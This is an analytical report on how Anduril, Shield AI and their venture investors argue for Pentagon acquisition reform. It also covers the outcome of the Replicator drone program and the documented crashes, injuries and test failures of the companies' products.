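# Defense Startups and Their Investors on Speed, Acquisition Reform and Autonomous Weapons

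## The argument that buying rules, not testing, hold back new weapons

Defense startups are young companies, most of them backed by venture capital, that develop weapons and military software largely with investors' money and then offer them to governments. Anduril Industries and Shield AI are among the largest in the United States. Both make autonomous systems, which are machines that carry out some tasks, such as navigating or finding targets, without a person steering them. Much of what they want to sell is attritable, meaning cheap enough that a commander can accept losing it in use. The two companies, which sell these machines, and their investors, who own shares in the companies, argue that the US military gets them too slowly and in too small numbers. They blame the acquisition system and campaign to change it. That system consists of the rules, budgets and offices through which the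 Pentagon decides what to buy, pays for its development and orders it.

Palmer Luckey founded Anduril in 2017 with several partners, after selling his virtual-reality company Oculus to Facebook for $2 billion, according to Michigan Public (2024). Brian Schimpf, a co-founder and the chief executive, had spent about ten years at the data-analysis company Palantir. Anduril develops products with its own money and then sells them to the government. Fortune (2025) contrasts this model with the older practice of developing weapons at taxpayers' expense. Anduril's central product is Lattice, software that combines sensor data and directs groups of autonomous machines.

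The brothers Ryan and Brandon Tseng founded Shield AI in 2015. Ryan had already built and sold a technology company, and Brandon had served as a Navy SEAL. The company's main product is software that flies an aircraft without GPS, a communications link or a remote pilot. It also makes the V-BAT, a drone that takes off and lands vertically.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a venture capital firm that has invested in Anduril. Its American Dynamism practice invests in defense, aerospace, manufacturing and other work the firm deems in the national interest. Katherine Boyle, who co-leads the practice, is one of the campaign's main writers.

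### How the Pentagon ordinarily buys a weapon

A purchase usually starts with a requirement, a document in which one of the armed services states what a new system must do, such as how fast and how far it must fly and with what load. Officials at many levels review it. The service must then request money in the federal budget years ahead. Richard Jenkins, whose company Saildrone makes unmanned boats, told a September 2024 hearing that a service that wants more of a proven product today may wait two years for the appropriation (House Armed Services Committee transcript, *Fielding Technology and Innovation*, 2026). People in the industry call this gap the valley of death because a small company can run out of cash during it.

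The Pentagon then awards a contract. For development work this is often a cost-plus contract, which covers the company's costs and adds a fee as profit. The company designs the system and builds prototypes, and testing begins.

Engineers use developmental testing to find and fix faults during design. In operational testing, which federal law requires, ordinary troops use the system in realistic conditions to see whether it works. The Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational testing. In a briefing, DOT&E (2011) likened developmental testing to a progress report and operational testing to a grade. The factory usually makes a small batch first, and the decision to produce at full rate comes after the operational test.

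The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, reviews the costliest weapon programs every year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) put the average time to deliver a capability at more than 12 years. That average is measured from the start of a program, so it excludes the years a requirement spends in review beforehand.

### The case against the acquisition system

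Anduril made this case in a 2022 document, "Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy". The company traced the problem to the early 1960s, when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara introduced a planning and budgeting system to cut waste and make spending predictable. McNamara did not expect technological surprises from the Soviet Union, so he gave up little by favoring predictability. Anduril argues that China does produce such surprises. *Anduril releases mission document*, a post on the defense-buying blog Acquisition Talk, lists the five failures the company found: lengthy procedures, onerous specifications, little spending by contractors on their own research, competitions that reward proposals over performance, and tolerance of programs that fail for years.

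Anduril's co-founder Trae Stephens explained how these failures reinforce one another in *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy* (2022), an essay that accompanied the document. He described contractors that wait for the government to specify a product and then bill it for every hour, whether or not anything works yet. When such a program runs late, officials can either cancel it and lose what they have spent or spend more. A contractor paid this way has little reason to risk its own money. Stephens put the industry's spending on its own research at 1 to 4 percent of revenue, compared with 10 to 20 percent at major technology companies.

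Schimpf has made a stronger claim about cost-plus contracts. In George and Schimpf's *How AI Is Changing Warfare with Brian Schimpf, CEO of Anduril* (2025), an interview by an a16z partner, he said that a contractor earns more profit when a program costs more. Taken literally, this is wrong, because federal law forbids contracts whose fee rises as a percentage of actual cost. A weaker version is defensible: a contractor that overruns gets its costs back, and a more expensive program justifies a larger fee on the next contract.

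Schimpf's testimony to Congress, *Industry Perspectives on Defense Innovation and Deterrence* (2023), sets out the remedy most clearly. In it he asked for "bake-offs", competitions between working products in place of written proposals. He wanted the Pentagon to follow these at once with a substantial production contract, and to reopen large programs to competition often. On those terms, he said, Anduril was building cheaper autonomous systems that factories could produce at scale within 18 to 24 months. He asked the Pentagon to add large numbers of cheap systems, not to stop buying aircraft carriers and other complex ones. He also granted that Congress had largely solved the problem of getting a first research or prototype contract, leaving the step from prototype to production. His argument is therefore as much about the size of orders as about rules, because a company that develops products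 with its own money needs a large order at the end, or its investors will not pay for the next product.

Shield AI wants to change an earlier step, the setting of requirements. In *Brandon Tseng’s Statement for U.S. House Armed Services Committee*, Tseng (2024) said that validating and funding a requirement can take three to 20 years and yields only a faster version of what the military already has. He would have commanders describe a problem, such as an area they cannot observe because an enemy jams GPS there, and let companies propose different solutions. Tseng wanted a quarter of all research, procurement, and operations and maintenance money spent this way within three years. That is a very large share, since operations and maintenance money also pays for fuel, repairs and training.

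In September 2025 a16z turned the general complaint into a legislative program of five reforms, set out in *Why America Needs Dynamic Defense Reform* (Ulevitch, Boyle and Cronin, 2025). "Commercial first" would oblige officials to buy existing commercial products where these are adequate, before paying for a special design. Portfolio acquisition would put one set of managers in charge of a group of related technologies, so that they could shift effort from a lagging project to one that works. (Acquisition Talk had named this as the gap in Anduril's 2022 recommendations.) A third reform would change how officials judge a bidder's record. A fourth would let more companies count as non-traditional defense contractors, a legal status that spares them much of the accounting and auditing required of established contractors. The fifth concerns officials' careers, which, in the campaign's view, reward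 caution more than results.

### Two rules in detail

The campaign is most persuasive on the past-performance rule. Before awarding a contract, officials ask for evidence that the bidder can do the work. According to a16z's *Defense Acquisition Reform*, a newsletter on the campaign's progress, they traditionally counted only earlier government defense contracts. A company with thousands of drones in commercial service therefore had no qualifying record, and could not get one without first winning the kind of contract that required it. The rule protects the government from untried suppliers, but having sold to the Pentagon before is a poor measure of whether a company's drones work.

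The other example is harder to judge. The Cost Accounting Standards are federal rules on how a contractor must record and charge its costs. A company loses non-traditional status if, in the year before the Pentagon invites bids, it performed a defense contract subject to the full standards. A startup that sells mostly to commercial customers but wins one such contract therefore faces the same accounting demands as Lockheed Martin on its next bid. According to a16z, meeting those demands can cost a startup more than its entire operating budget. This gives the startup a reason to turn down the contract that would make it a serious supplier.

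The investors instead want the test to be whether a company relies on the government to reimburse a significant part of its research and bidding costs. They reason that auditors should follow taxpayers' money. But a company that paid for its own research, which is Anduril's business model, could then keep the exemption however much it sold to the Pentagon.

### What Congress and the Pentagon changed

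The reformers campaigned to change the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defense policy, and the fiscal 2026 act gave them much of what they wanted. By a16z's own account, Congress let commercial use and commercial testing count as past performance, moved the Pentagon toward portfolios, raised the thresholds at which accounting rules apply, and changed how the Pentagon evaluates its procurement officers.

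Section 824 of the Senate's version would have required the Pentagon to buy commercial items by commercial procedures unless it needed a defense-specific system. Sheehy and Boyle (2025) praised such a requirement in *US could lose next major war due to Pentagon’s ‘broken’ acquisition system* while the bill was before Congress, but the final act widened the Pentagon's authority to buy commercially without requiring it to. Congress also declined to widen the definition of a non-traditional contractor as far as a16z had asked, though it exempted companies that already had the status from a number of regulations. a16z has asked Congress to include both the commercial-buying requirement and the wider definition in the fiscal 2027 act.

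The Secretary of Defense also issued two memoranda on November 7, 2025, following an executive order that April. One was to remake the acquisition system and the other to reform the joint process for approving requirements, which Tseng had complained about. GAO lists the aims as rebuilding the industrial base, empowering the workforce and making buying more flexible. On *A New Dawn of Defense Acquisition*, a podcast by the venture firm Shield Capital, a speaker welcomed the emphasis on faster sales to foreign governments, saying this would help companies invest in production. GAO was more skeptical, noting that the Pentagon had struggled to carry out earlier reforms with the same purpose and that programs had not become faster.

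### What the advocates have said about testing

None of the five reforms concerns testing, but the Stimson Center's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (2025) warned in October that the bill containing them would roll back testing requirements, along with disclosures that help the Pentagon learn what a product really costs. That criticism concerned a draft of the bill, not the law Congress passed.

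Christian Brose, then Anduril's chief strategy officer, made the plainest complaint from inside the companies. In *Rebuilding the Arsenal of Democracy*, Brose (2024) told a House committee that government makes production problems worse through "slow, onerous verification, certification, and testing burdens". He spent one sentence of a long statement on this and the rest blaming the design of the weapons. He said the military orders small numbers of very complex systems that need rare materials and specialized workers and that no factory can produce quickly.

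Schimpf wants more tests. In the interview, George and Schimpf discussed hypersonic weapons, which Schimpf said China tests hundreds of times a year and the United States four times. Because American tests are rare, every one has to succeed, so preparation is long and costly, which keeps tests rare. He also complained that the Pentagon answers each failure by adding an office to "check the homework" and say no. He did not name the test office, although the description could fit it. Luckey called the Air Force's evaluation of Anduril's Fury drone "very, very reasonable", according to Breaking Defense's *Shutdown will delay Air Force drone wingman’s first flight, Anduril executive says* (2025).

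Shield AI has taken a similar position. In *Brandon Tseng's statement for U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum*, Tseng (2023) called the validation of autonomous technology "paramount", above all for strikes, but also asked for regulatory waivers for national-security AI. At the 2024 hearing, he told the House Armed Services Committee that organizers of military exercises announce GPS and communications jamming, then cancel it because they know too much equipment would fail. He wanted those failures to happen in peacetime.

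The companies' leaders want government testing to be faster and more frequent, and they have not campaigned to abolish it. Some also want fewer officials to have the power to stop a program. Stephens would go further and make deployment part of development, shipping products early to see where they fail. That practice comes from commercial software, where a failure in a customer's hands usually does little harm, but a weapon that fails can kill its user.

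### Why weapons programs run late

The fullest evidence on how much time the Pentagon could save by testing less comes from its own test office. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) examined 115 programs that were delayed by at least six months and recorded every reason that contributed. Most programs had more than one reason, so the shares below add up to more than 100 percent.

| Reason that contributed to the delay | Programs (of 115) | Share |
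|---|---|---|
| Fault found in developmental or operational testing | 87 | 76% |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 | 63% |
| Manufacturing, software or integration | 61 | 53% |
| Trouble in holding a test | 26 | 23% |

The first and last rows are easy to confuse, but the argument depends on the difference between them. Trouble in holding a test means that the ship was at sea, the target drones had not arrived or the instruments failed. Better-run tests would save this time, but all 26 programs with such trouble had at least one other cause of delay, so fixing the tests alone would not have put any of them on schedule.

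When a weapon fails a test, the test still takes only its planned weeks, but engineers then spend months or years repairing the fault. Canceling the test would get the program to production sooner but leave the fault in the weapon. Troops would find it later, after the factory had built copies that need the same repair. *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon Testing Benefits* (2015), a summary of a GAO study by the watchdog group POGO, reports significant cost, schedule and performance problems where testing and production overlapped too much.

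A failed test also does not always keep a weapon from the troops. Operational testing in 2002 showed that the Patriot PAC-3 air-defense system missed some of its key performance requirements, and the Army put off the full-rate production decision, eventually by at least 15 years. DOT&E counts this as the longest delay in its study, but the Army kept buying missiles and the military had the weapon throughout. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units performed well against simple ballistic missiles but also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three allied airmen.

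There is reason to question the impartiality of those who did the counting, since Inside Defense noted at the time that the study could help the test office's supporters in Congress in an expected fight over its independence. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *DoD testers not to blame for delays* (2011) reported on a Pentagon review of 40 late programs, in which faults found by testing had delayed 37, and for much longer than testing itself ever did. Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, signed the memo together with the head of the test office, and he had no stake in making the testers look good. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) found that oversight of operational testing had caused few significant disputes and only limited increases in cost and schedule.

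The recent record partly supports the reformers. Like Tseng, GAO names overly prescriptive requirements among the causes of delay, and in the 2014 study nearly two thirds of the late programs had trouble with funding, scheduling or management. But GAO's one recommendation in 2026 concerned immature technology. The Pentagon already has a faster route with lighter procedures, the middle tier of acquisition, which should take a program through rapid prototyping or fielding in five years. This route did not help programs whose technology did not yet work. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered it with technologies that were not ready, and programs that GAO reviewed were ending without anything the military could field.

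This finding fits Schimpf's proposal better than it fits a simple call for deregulation. A company that must bring a working product to a bake-off has to mature its technology first, and the bake-off is itself a test. Early tests seem to help. GAO found in 2020 that programs that tested an integrated prototype by the main design review had less schedule growth than those that did not. The Pentagon would need more ranges, targets and test units to run more early tests, and DOT&E reported in 2017 that much of the range infrastructure was over 50 years old.

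The delay studies have two limits that strengthen the companies' case. They measure slippage against a plan, so a year of testing scheduled from the start does not count as delay. They also cover mainly large programs such as warships, fighters and satellites. Six months of operational testing is a small part of a 12-year program but a third of an 18-month one, so lighter testing might save a meaningful amount of time on cheap drones. The Pentagon could save much of that time more safely by giving prototypes to ordinary troops early and keeping the jamming on during tests.

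## Replicator: what was bought, from whom and what arrived

On August 28, 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, promising that the US military would field thousands of attritable autonomous systems in several domains, such as air and sea, within 18 to 24 months. Hicks wanted to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops with machines that cost more to shoot down than to build. As a Russian example, Scharre (2023) told Congress in *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change* that Ukrainian troops let the Orlan-10 drone, which costs about $100,000, fly past because the missiles that could hit it are scarce.

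Hicks also wanted to show the Pentagon a faster way to buy that it could reuse for other weapons, so Replicator is the closest thing to a test of the startups' claim that the acquisition system is what holds such machines back. In November 2024 an Anduril spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the company "was founded specifically to achieve the stated goals of the Replicator initiative". Hicks had promoted the program that January at a16z's American Dynamism Summit (a16z, *Collaborative Disruption at the DoD with Kathleen Hicks and Sharon Weinberger*, 2024).

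### How Hicks sped up the purchases

Hicks, the program's founder, asked Congress for no new powers. *Move Fast and Scale*, a 2026 history she wrote with her speechwriter, Sherman, attributes this to Senate appropriators, who had insisted in July 2023 that new projects go through existing procedures, with the armed services in charge of their own purchases. Her team therefore looked for drones that the services were already developing or buying, and moved those through the approvals faster.

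Ordinarily, a regional command, the Joint Staff and a service confirm one after another, by memo, that the military needs a system. Confirming needs and choosing systems this way can take one to two years. For Replicator, officials from these offices confirmed the need together on a secure call while other staff checked factories, prices and existing contracts. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, coordinated the work. Senior leaders first met on the program in late September 2023, and Hicks approved the first group of systems before Christmas.

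Hicks cut the process from a year or two to three months, which is good evidence that the startups are right about slow approvals. It is weaker evidence for the laws they want, because she did it under the old laws. Aditi Kumar, DIU's deputy director at the time, said on a panel in the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025) that the Pentagon's trouble with innovation lay more in its culture than in its legal authority or budget. But Hicks's method relied on constant attention from the Pentagon's second-ranking official. T.S. Allen, who directed the drone effort at DIU, told the same panel that a deputy secretary could not give that attention to fifty programs.

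Replicator's funding was small by Pentagon standards. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) identifies about $500 million for fiscal 2024. The Pentagon asked to shift $300 million from existing programs, and Congress appropriated another $200 million. The Pentagon requested $500 million more for fiscal 2025.

### The systems and their makers

The Pentagon has named only some of the systems it chose. In May 2024 it named one, the Switchblade 600. That November it named several more in *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous Capabilities* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2024). It also picked seven companies to supply software for communications and for controlling groups of drones.

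| Maker | System | What it is | Public status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AeroVironment | Switchblade 600 | Loitering munition | Confirmed |
| Anduril | Altius-600 | Loitering munition, for the Marines | Confirmed |
| Anduril | Ghost-X | Small reconnaissance drone, for the Army | Confirmed |
| Anduril | Barracuda-500 | Low-cost cruise missile | Anduril confirmed as one of four prototype makers in the Air Force's Enterprise Test Vehicle program |
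| Anduril | Dive-LD | Underwater drone | Reported, not confirmed |
| Anduril | Lattice | Software for coordinating mixed groups of drones | Software contract |
| Performance Drone Works | C-100 | Small reconnaissance drone, for the Army | Confirmed |

Anduril has more entries than any other company, but the largest order by number went to AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade 600. Air Force Times' *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* reported in January 2025 that the Pentagon planned to deliver 2,500 to 3,000 systems, more than half of them Switchblade 600s. AeroVironment is publicly traded and sold drones to the military long before Anduril existed, and Ukrainian troops were already using its Switchblades. A program that buys weapons ready to order will favor companies already producing them.

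Shield AI held no publicly named Replicator award, either for aircraft or among the seven software contracts. It may have held a secret one, since the Pentagon classified some selections, including long-range strike weapons and unmanned vessels.

By the Pentagon's count in November 2024, officials had considered more than 500 companies and awarded contracts to more than 30, of which 75 percent were non-traditional defense contractors. More than 50 other companies worked as subcontractors. Newcomers could therefore win work, but these figures do not show whether they got large orders, because a company building one prototype counts the same as AeroVironment. The figures also do not cover the step from prototype to production, which Schimpf had called the remaining obstacle.

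### What reached the troops by August 2025

Replicator almost certainly missed its goal, though no official total is public. Allen told the Brookings panel in August 2025 that his team had delivered "hundreds of drones" by the time he left early that summer, and that thousands more were on contract and still being built. He called this "mission accomplished". The Congressional Research Service also reports that only hundreds had arrived by the deadline, but it relies on one former official.

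DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025) also attributed the same estimate to several current and former officials. The Pentagon declined to give the outlet a status, a cost or a measure of progress. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had testified in June that the program had made "enormous strides" toward fielding thousands, but did not say it had fielded them. Hicks and Sherman write that the program was on track when they left office in January 2025. They say they do not know whether industry delivered enough by August, and that the military may have reached the goal since.

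The drones that did arrive were useful but needed more work. Allen described an Army brigade whose commander had no modern drones when he took over. Replicator supplied Switchblade 600s, Ghost-Xs and C-100s, and in exercises the commander found them among his most lethal weapons. His staff then spent about an hour telling Allen's team what still needed fixing. Allen thought land forces needed about ten times what Replicator had delivered.

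The drones were less suited to a war in the Pacific. According to Air Force Times, most had a relatively short range and would struggle to reach the fighting. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the region, suggested launching them from ships. At the start of 2025, the military was still working out how to protect the drones from jamming and how to make different models operate together. A harsher commentary, Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026), describes persistent technical faults, drones that were too expensive and slow to build in quantity, and some candidate systems that existed only as concepts.

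### Why it fell short

Congress passed the fiscal 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. The stopgap law that replaced it largely kept Pentagon money in the previous year's amounts and categories. Hicks and Sherman stress these budget problems, which caused the kind of delay the startups complain about, but the two are also defending their own program. Nobody has published an estimate of how many drones the late budgets held up.

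Flexible funding did help. Kumar credited Congress with giving DIU funds that could move from research to production without a new approval. General David Berger, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, told the panel he wanted more flexibility. If ten companies try something and two pull ahead, he said, officials should be able to move the other eight companies' money to those two within the year. This is close to what a16z wants from portfolio acquisition. The Congressional Research Service notes the objection that such funding weakens Congress's control over spending.

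*For Replicator to Work, the Pentagon Needs to Directly Help with Production* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warned ten days after the announcement that industry could not reach the necessary scale of production by itself. Kumar recalled that AeroVironment was still making Switchblades in single digits when they were chosen for Replicator. She expected some newer companies would not reach hundreds or thousands within two years. Batteries were another weak point, because China and Malaysia process most of the minerals in them.

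The startups explain this too by saying that companies do not build factories until they have large orders. Christian Brose of Anduril told Air Force Times that Replicator may have been too small for what the defense of Taiwan required, even if it met its targets. But Hicks allowed the same 18 to 24 months in which Schimpf had said factories could produce Anduril's systems at scale, so Replicator could have been a test of his claim. Because the Pentagon has not published deliveries by company, outsiders cannot tell whether he was right.

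**Technical immaturity.** Kumar said that when Hicks promised thousands of systems, everyone thought first about hardware, but the real challenge turned out to be software. She said that controlling more than about 30 machines together is much harder than controlling fewer, and that the Pentagon had not solved this problem. Allen's team spent about six months gathering test and combat data scattered across the department before developers could train the software. Responsible Statecraft, an outlet critical of the program, recounts that the Pentagon paused a software contract with L3Harris after drone boats collided. In the Enterprise Test Vehicle program, four companies were still building prototypes nine months before the deadline.

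These problems fit GAO's finding that the Pentagon's faster buying route did not help programs whose technology did not yet work. Slow purchasing does not explain them, and the startups' general argument gives no reason to expect them. Schimpf's bake-offs might have exposed some of the faults before the Pentagon placed large orders, which is a reason to prefer his version of reform to one that only shortens approvals.

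DIU had no authority to classify information, so another office wrote the rules on what Replicator's staff could disclose, and it didn't finish until spring 2024. Hicks and Sherman acknowledge that the secrecy was awkward for commercial companies that needed to show private investors their orders. Its main effect was to prevent outsiders from judging the program. There is no sign that it delayed deliveries much, since troops received the first systems within weeks of the May 2024 announcement.

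### What remains classified

The Pentagon has not released a full list of systems, the number of each that it ordered or received, or the value of each company's contract. According to Hicks and Sherman, the true amount for fiscal 2024 was higher than the $200 million that Congress acknowledged. The money went to existing budget lines for the chosen systems, and Congress and the Pentagon agreed not to name those lines because the names would have shown what kinds of drones Replicator was buying. Some members of Congress said they also had trouble getting information.

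Public figures of roughly $1 billion over two years for 2,500 to 3,000 systems give a crude average of $330,000 to $400,000 each. This average includes software and combines small drones with larger machines, so it is not the price of any particular system. Outsiders also cannot tell what share of the money went to Anduril, or whether its drones arrived faster than AeroVironment's.

### The successors

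Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, announced a second phase, Replicator 2, in September 2024 to buy defenses against small drones. Hegseth moved its resources to a new joint task force in August 2025, and the task force announced its first purchase the following January. The original drone portfolio went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new body within US Special Operations Command, according to a Pentagon statement to The Washington Times (2025). In December 2025, Paparo said that Replicator was "very much alive" and that his forces were exercising with it.

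DAWG's budget for fiscal 2026 was $225.9 million. The Trump administration requested $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, according to Defense One, about 240 times as much. Only about $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget. The rest depended on Congress passing a separate reconciliation bill, which would give DAWG up to five years to commit the money. The Pentagon chose Shield AI's Hivemind software to pilot LUCAS, a cheap attack drone, a role the company had not publicly had under Replicator.

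The Drone Dominance program comes closer to what Schimpf asked for, because companies would compete with products and the survivors would get larger orders. Under the plan described in the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, 12 companies would build 30,000 small attack drones between February and July 2026 at $5,000 each. Over three further rounds, the Pentagon would cut the field to five companies, raise the order to 150,000 drones and bring the price down to $2,300. These drones are far cheaper than the $150,000 to $200,000 Kumar gave as a typical American price, so success with them would not show that industry can mass-produce the longer-range machines a Pacific war requires.

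Hegseth has since announced a command for such weapons. In a speech on September 30, he promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale", according to Vincent (2026) in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops*. He also announced a separate project on the future of warfare, with Anduril's Palmer Luckey as one of its three directors. The command still needs legislation from Congress, and the Pentagon's target for establishing it is October 1, 2027.

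## Crashes and test failures at Anduril and Shield AI

Replicator's unfinished software did not work despite faster approvals. Outsiders find it harder to judge how finished Anduril's and Shield AI's own products are, because neither company publishes a count of its failures. Most of what the public knows about them comes from documents journalists obtained and insiders they spoke to in 2025 and 2026.

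How much a failure matters also depends on where it happens. Engineers expect to break prototypes on a test range, but a demonstration or exercise is supposed to show that a product is further along. By the time troops take a drone into combat, someone has paid for it and is relying on it.

### What went wrong at Anduril

Two investigations appeared a day apart in November 2025: Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* and a Wall Street Journal report, which The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarizes. Together they describe these problems.

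| Product | What happened | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fury, a jet drone meant to fly beside piloted fighters | Engine damage on the ground, summer 2025 | Development test |
| Anvil, a drone that intercepts other drones | Crash that started a 22-acre fire in Oregon, August 2025 | Development test |
| Altius, a drone for surveillance or strikes | Two crashes at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, November 2025 | Demonstration, according to the Air Force |
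| Lattice, running drone boats | More than a dozen boats stopped in the water, May 2025 | Navy exercise |
| Ghost-X, a small reconnaissance helicopter | Spin and crash landing near soldiers in Germany, January 2025 | Army exercise |
| Ghost, its predecessor | Trouble with Russian jamming, from 2022 | Combat in Ukraine |
| Altius | Crashes and missed targets, until Ukrainian users gave it up in 2024 | Combat in Ukraine |

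The Fury damage matters least. The Daily Wire, in an article defending Anduril, attributes it to a nail discovered after a ground run. Engineers run an engine on the ground to find problems before takeoff, although a stray nail is more a sign of poor tidiness than of a problem with the aircraft. *Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA makes first flight* (Cushman, 2025) reports that Fury flew in late October, 556 days after development began. Older companies also have accidents with new aircraft. General Atomics, a long-established drone maker, paused flights after its competing drone wingman had a mishap just after takeoff, according to the company's *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026).

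The boat failure was more serious because other vessels were nearby. According to the Journal's account, excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when many of them rejected their instructions and went idle. Crews towed them through the night and finished at nine the next morning. In a routine follow-up report, four sailors complained of safety and security violations and wrote that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software at once.

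The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril blamed a software fault, which it said it fixed before testing resumed. This explanation addresses the technical complaint but not the one about Anduril's representatives. L3Harris, an established contractor, also had trouble with drone boats that summer. The Pentagon paused a contract that Station HYPO (2025), reprinting Reuters, valued at close to $20 million.

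The Navy has since used Lattice in a much harder event. During the 2026 RIMPAC exercise, it sent armed drone boats running the software against the retired warship Peleliu, according to Sandboxx (2026). The boats hit their target, which suggests that the software had improved, although the ship could not return fire.

### Anduril's reply, and where it holds

Anduril answered in a blog post, which Chomsky summarizes in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. "We do fail … a lot," the company wrote. It said that more than 200 engineers at six sites run thousands of tests a year, and that journalists had picked out a handful of failures and removed the context. As an example of its approach, Anduril described a trial in which an Altius launch tube recoiled dangerously because of a software fault. Engineers paused the demonstration, fixed the fault and flew the drone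 two days later.

The company also suspected its competitors of feeding the stories to the press. Schimpf told Semafor that established contractors were right, from their own point of view, to try to knock Anduril down and that "they're gonna fight dirty" (Albergotti (2025), in *Anduril CEO*). Competitors may have passed material to reporters, but that would not make it false. Reuters relied on an Air Force test summary and more than a dozen interviews, and the Journal relied on a report by serving sailors.

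The main argument has merit. Hart writes in Pirate Wires that testing weapons until they failed helped the United States build better ones faster than the Soviet Union during the Cold War. GAO's evidence in favor of early prototype tests also supports the argument. A company whose tests never broke anything would probably be testing too gently. But "thousands of tests" shows only that the reported failures are a small share of all the tests. Anduril has not said how many other tests failed, and Reuters could not determine how many Altius test flights had failed.

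The reply fits Fury well but Altius badly, because Anduril had called Altius battle-ready and had been shipping it to Ukraine since 2023. At Eglin, a military plane released an Altius to test whether it could fly and conduct surveillance, and the drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second spiraled down in a separate test soon after. Anduril's spokesperson, Shannon Prior, said that the company pushes its systems to the limit in order to learn, and that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. But Anduril also advertised that Altius could launch from the ground, the air or the sea, and if it was already doing so before the test, launching from an aircraft was not a new limit. The Air Force may have been trying a new version or a new release method, but its special operations command confirmed only that the demonstration took place.

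### Ghost and Altius in Ukraine

Anduril sent about 40 Ghosts to Ukraine early in the war. Russian jamming of satellite navigation disrupted their flights, and a person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood the effects of jamming and terrain. Prior replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the time. Anduril kept engineers in Ukraine at its own expense, redesigned the aircraft and delivered the Ghost-X to the front in December 2023. The company says the new model later passed US government tests against electronic warfare.

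Trae Stephens recommends roughly this method. Its drawback here was that Ukrainian soldiers flew the unsuccessful version in a war. Some of the problems might have emerged earlier in American exercises if organizers had left the jamming on, as Brandon Tseng has urged.

The Ghost-X that spun out of control in Germany had a rotor problem, which Anduril says it fixed before soldiers used the drone in the exercise. An Army spokesperson said the Ghost-X had performed strongly in cold, heat and at high altitude but needed better power management in extreme cold. These comments support Anduril's view that the crash was one fault in a useful drone. By Anduril's count, 13 Army units flew the Ghost-X for more than 1,200 hours in a year.

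The evidence on Altius conflicts. TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* says that soldiers in Ukraine's SBU security service found that the drones crashed and missed their targets, and that Ukrainian forces stopped using them in 2024. Luckey said in March 2025 that Altius had destroyed "hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets". That month Britain announced a £30 million contract, paid from an international fund, to send Ukraine more of the drones for use in the Black Sea. The British defense ministry later said the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied. Both accounts could be true, since a drone that fails over trenches where signals are jammed may do better over open water, and Anduril may have improved the drone in the meantime. Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment on the drones' performance, so outsiders cannot check Luckey's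 claim.

Anduril acknowledged that both drones had struggled early in the war, when jamming left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15 percent. It argues that an "85 percent solution" today is better than a perfect one that comes too late. That is sensible when buying weapons in a hurry, but buyers need to know that the drone is at 85 percent rather than 15, and the company's descriptions of Altius as ready for battle did not help them judge that.

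### The Army's security warning

Lattice also underlies a prototype of the Army's Next Generation Command and Control, a network meant to give commanders shared data about the battlefield. Anduril is building it with Palantir and other companies. Reuters (2025) reported on October 3 that an internal Army memo called the system "very high risk". The memo warned that the Army could not control which data users saw, see what they did with it or verify that the software was secure.

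A drone crash is obvious, but an enemy who got into a command network might read plans for months before anyone noticed. Anduril says that early security reviews found vulnerabilities in the testing environment and that developers corrected them within weeks. If so, the reviews came at the right time, while the system was still a prototype. Schimpf has complained about Pentagon offices doing this kind of checking.

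### Shield AI's V-BAT

Shield AI acquired the V-BAT drone in 2021 by buying its maker, Martin UAV. The drone costs about $1 million, and Shield AI describes its enclosed rotor as a safety feature.

Shield AI's V-BAT drone has badly injured two people. In April 2024, one partly severed the fingers of a US Navy official during a test. Shield AI responded with new landing gear and warning stickers near the propeller, and Ryan Tseng, then chief executive, called the result "a radically better airplane". On May 12, 2026, a V-BAT propeller severed two fingers of a Romanian Navy official and fractured a third during training on a boat off Texas. Jeans disclosed the second injury the following month in a Reuters investigation, *Drone crashes and severed fingers*.

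Shield AI said that the product had no defect and that someone had violated established safety procedures, but it did not say what the violation was. Romania's defense ministry said it was too early to assign fault. Even if the company is right, the changes it had made earlier to keep hands away from the propeller failed in this case.

Jeans also found many crashes. Two people with knowledge of the matter said that crashes in testing or training had destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in Shield AI's own fleet over 18 months. Another V-BAT crash-landed on a runway in Portugal in September 2025, at a NATO-led event held to demonstrate unmanned systems. In February 2026 the company paused flights for several weeks after a series of crashes, one of which set fire to more than 40 acres of grass in Texas.

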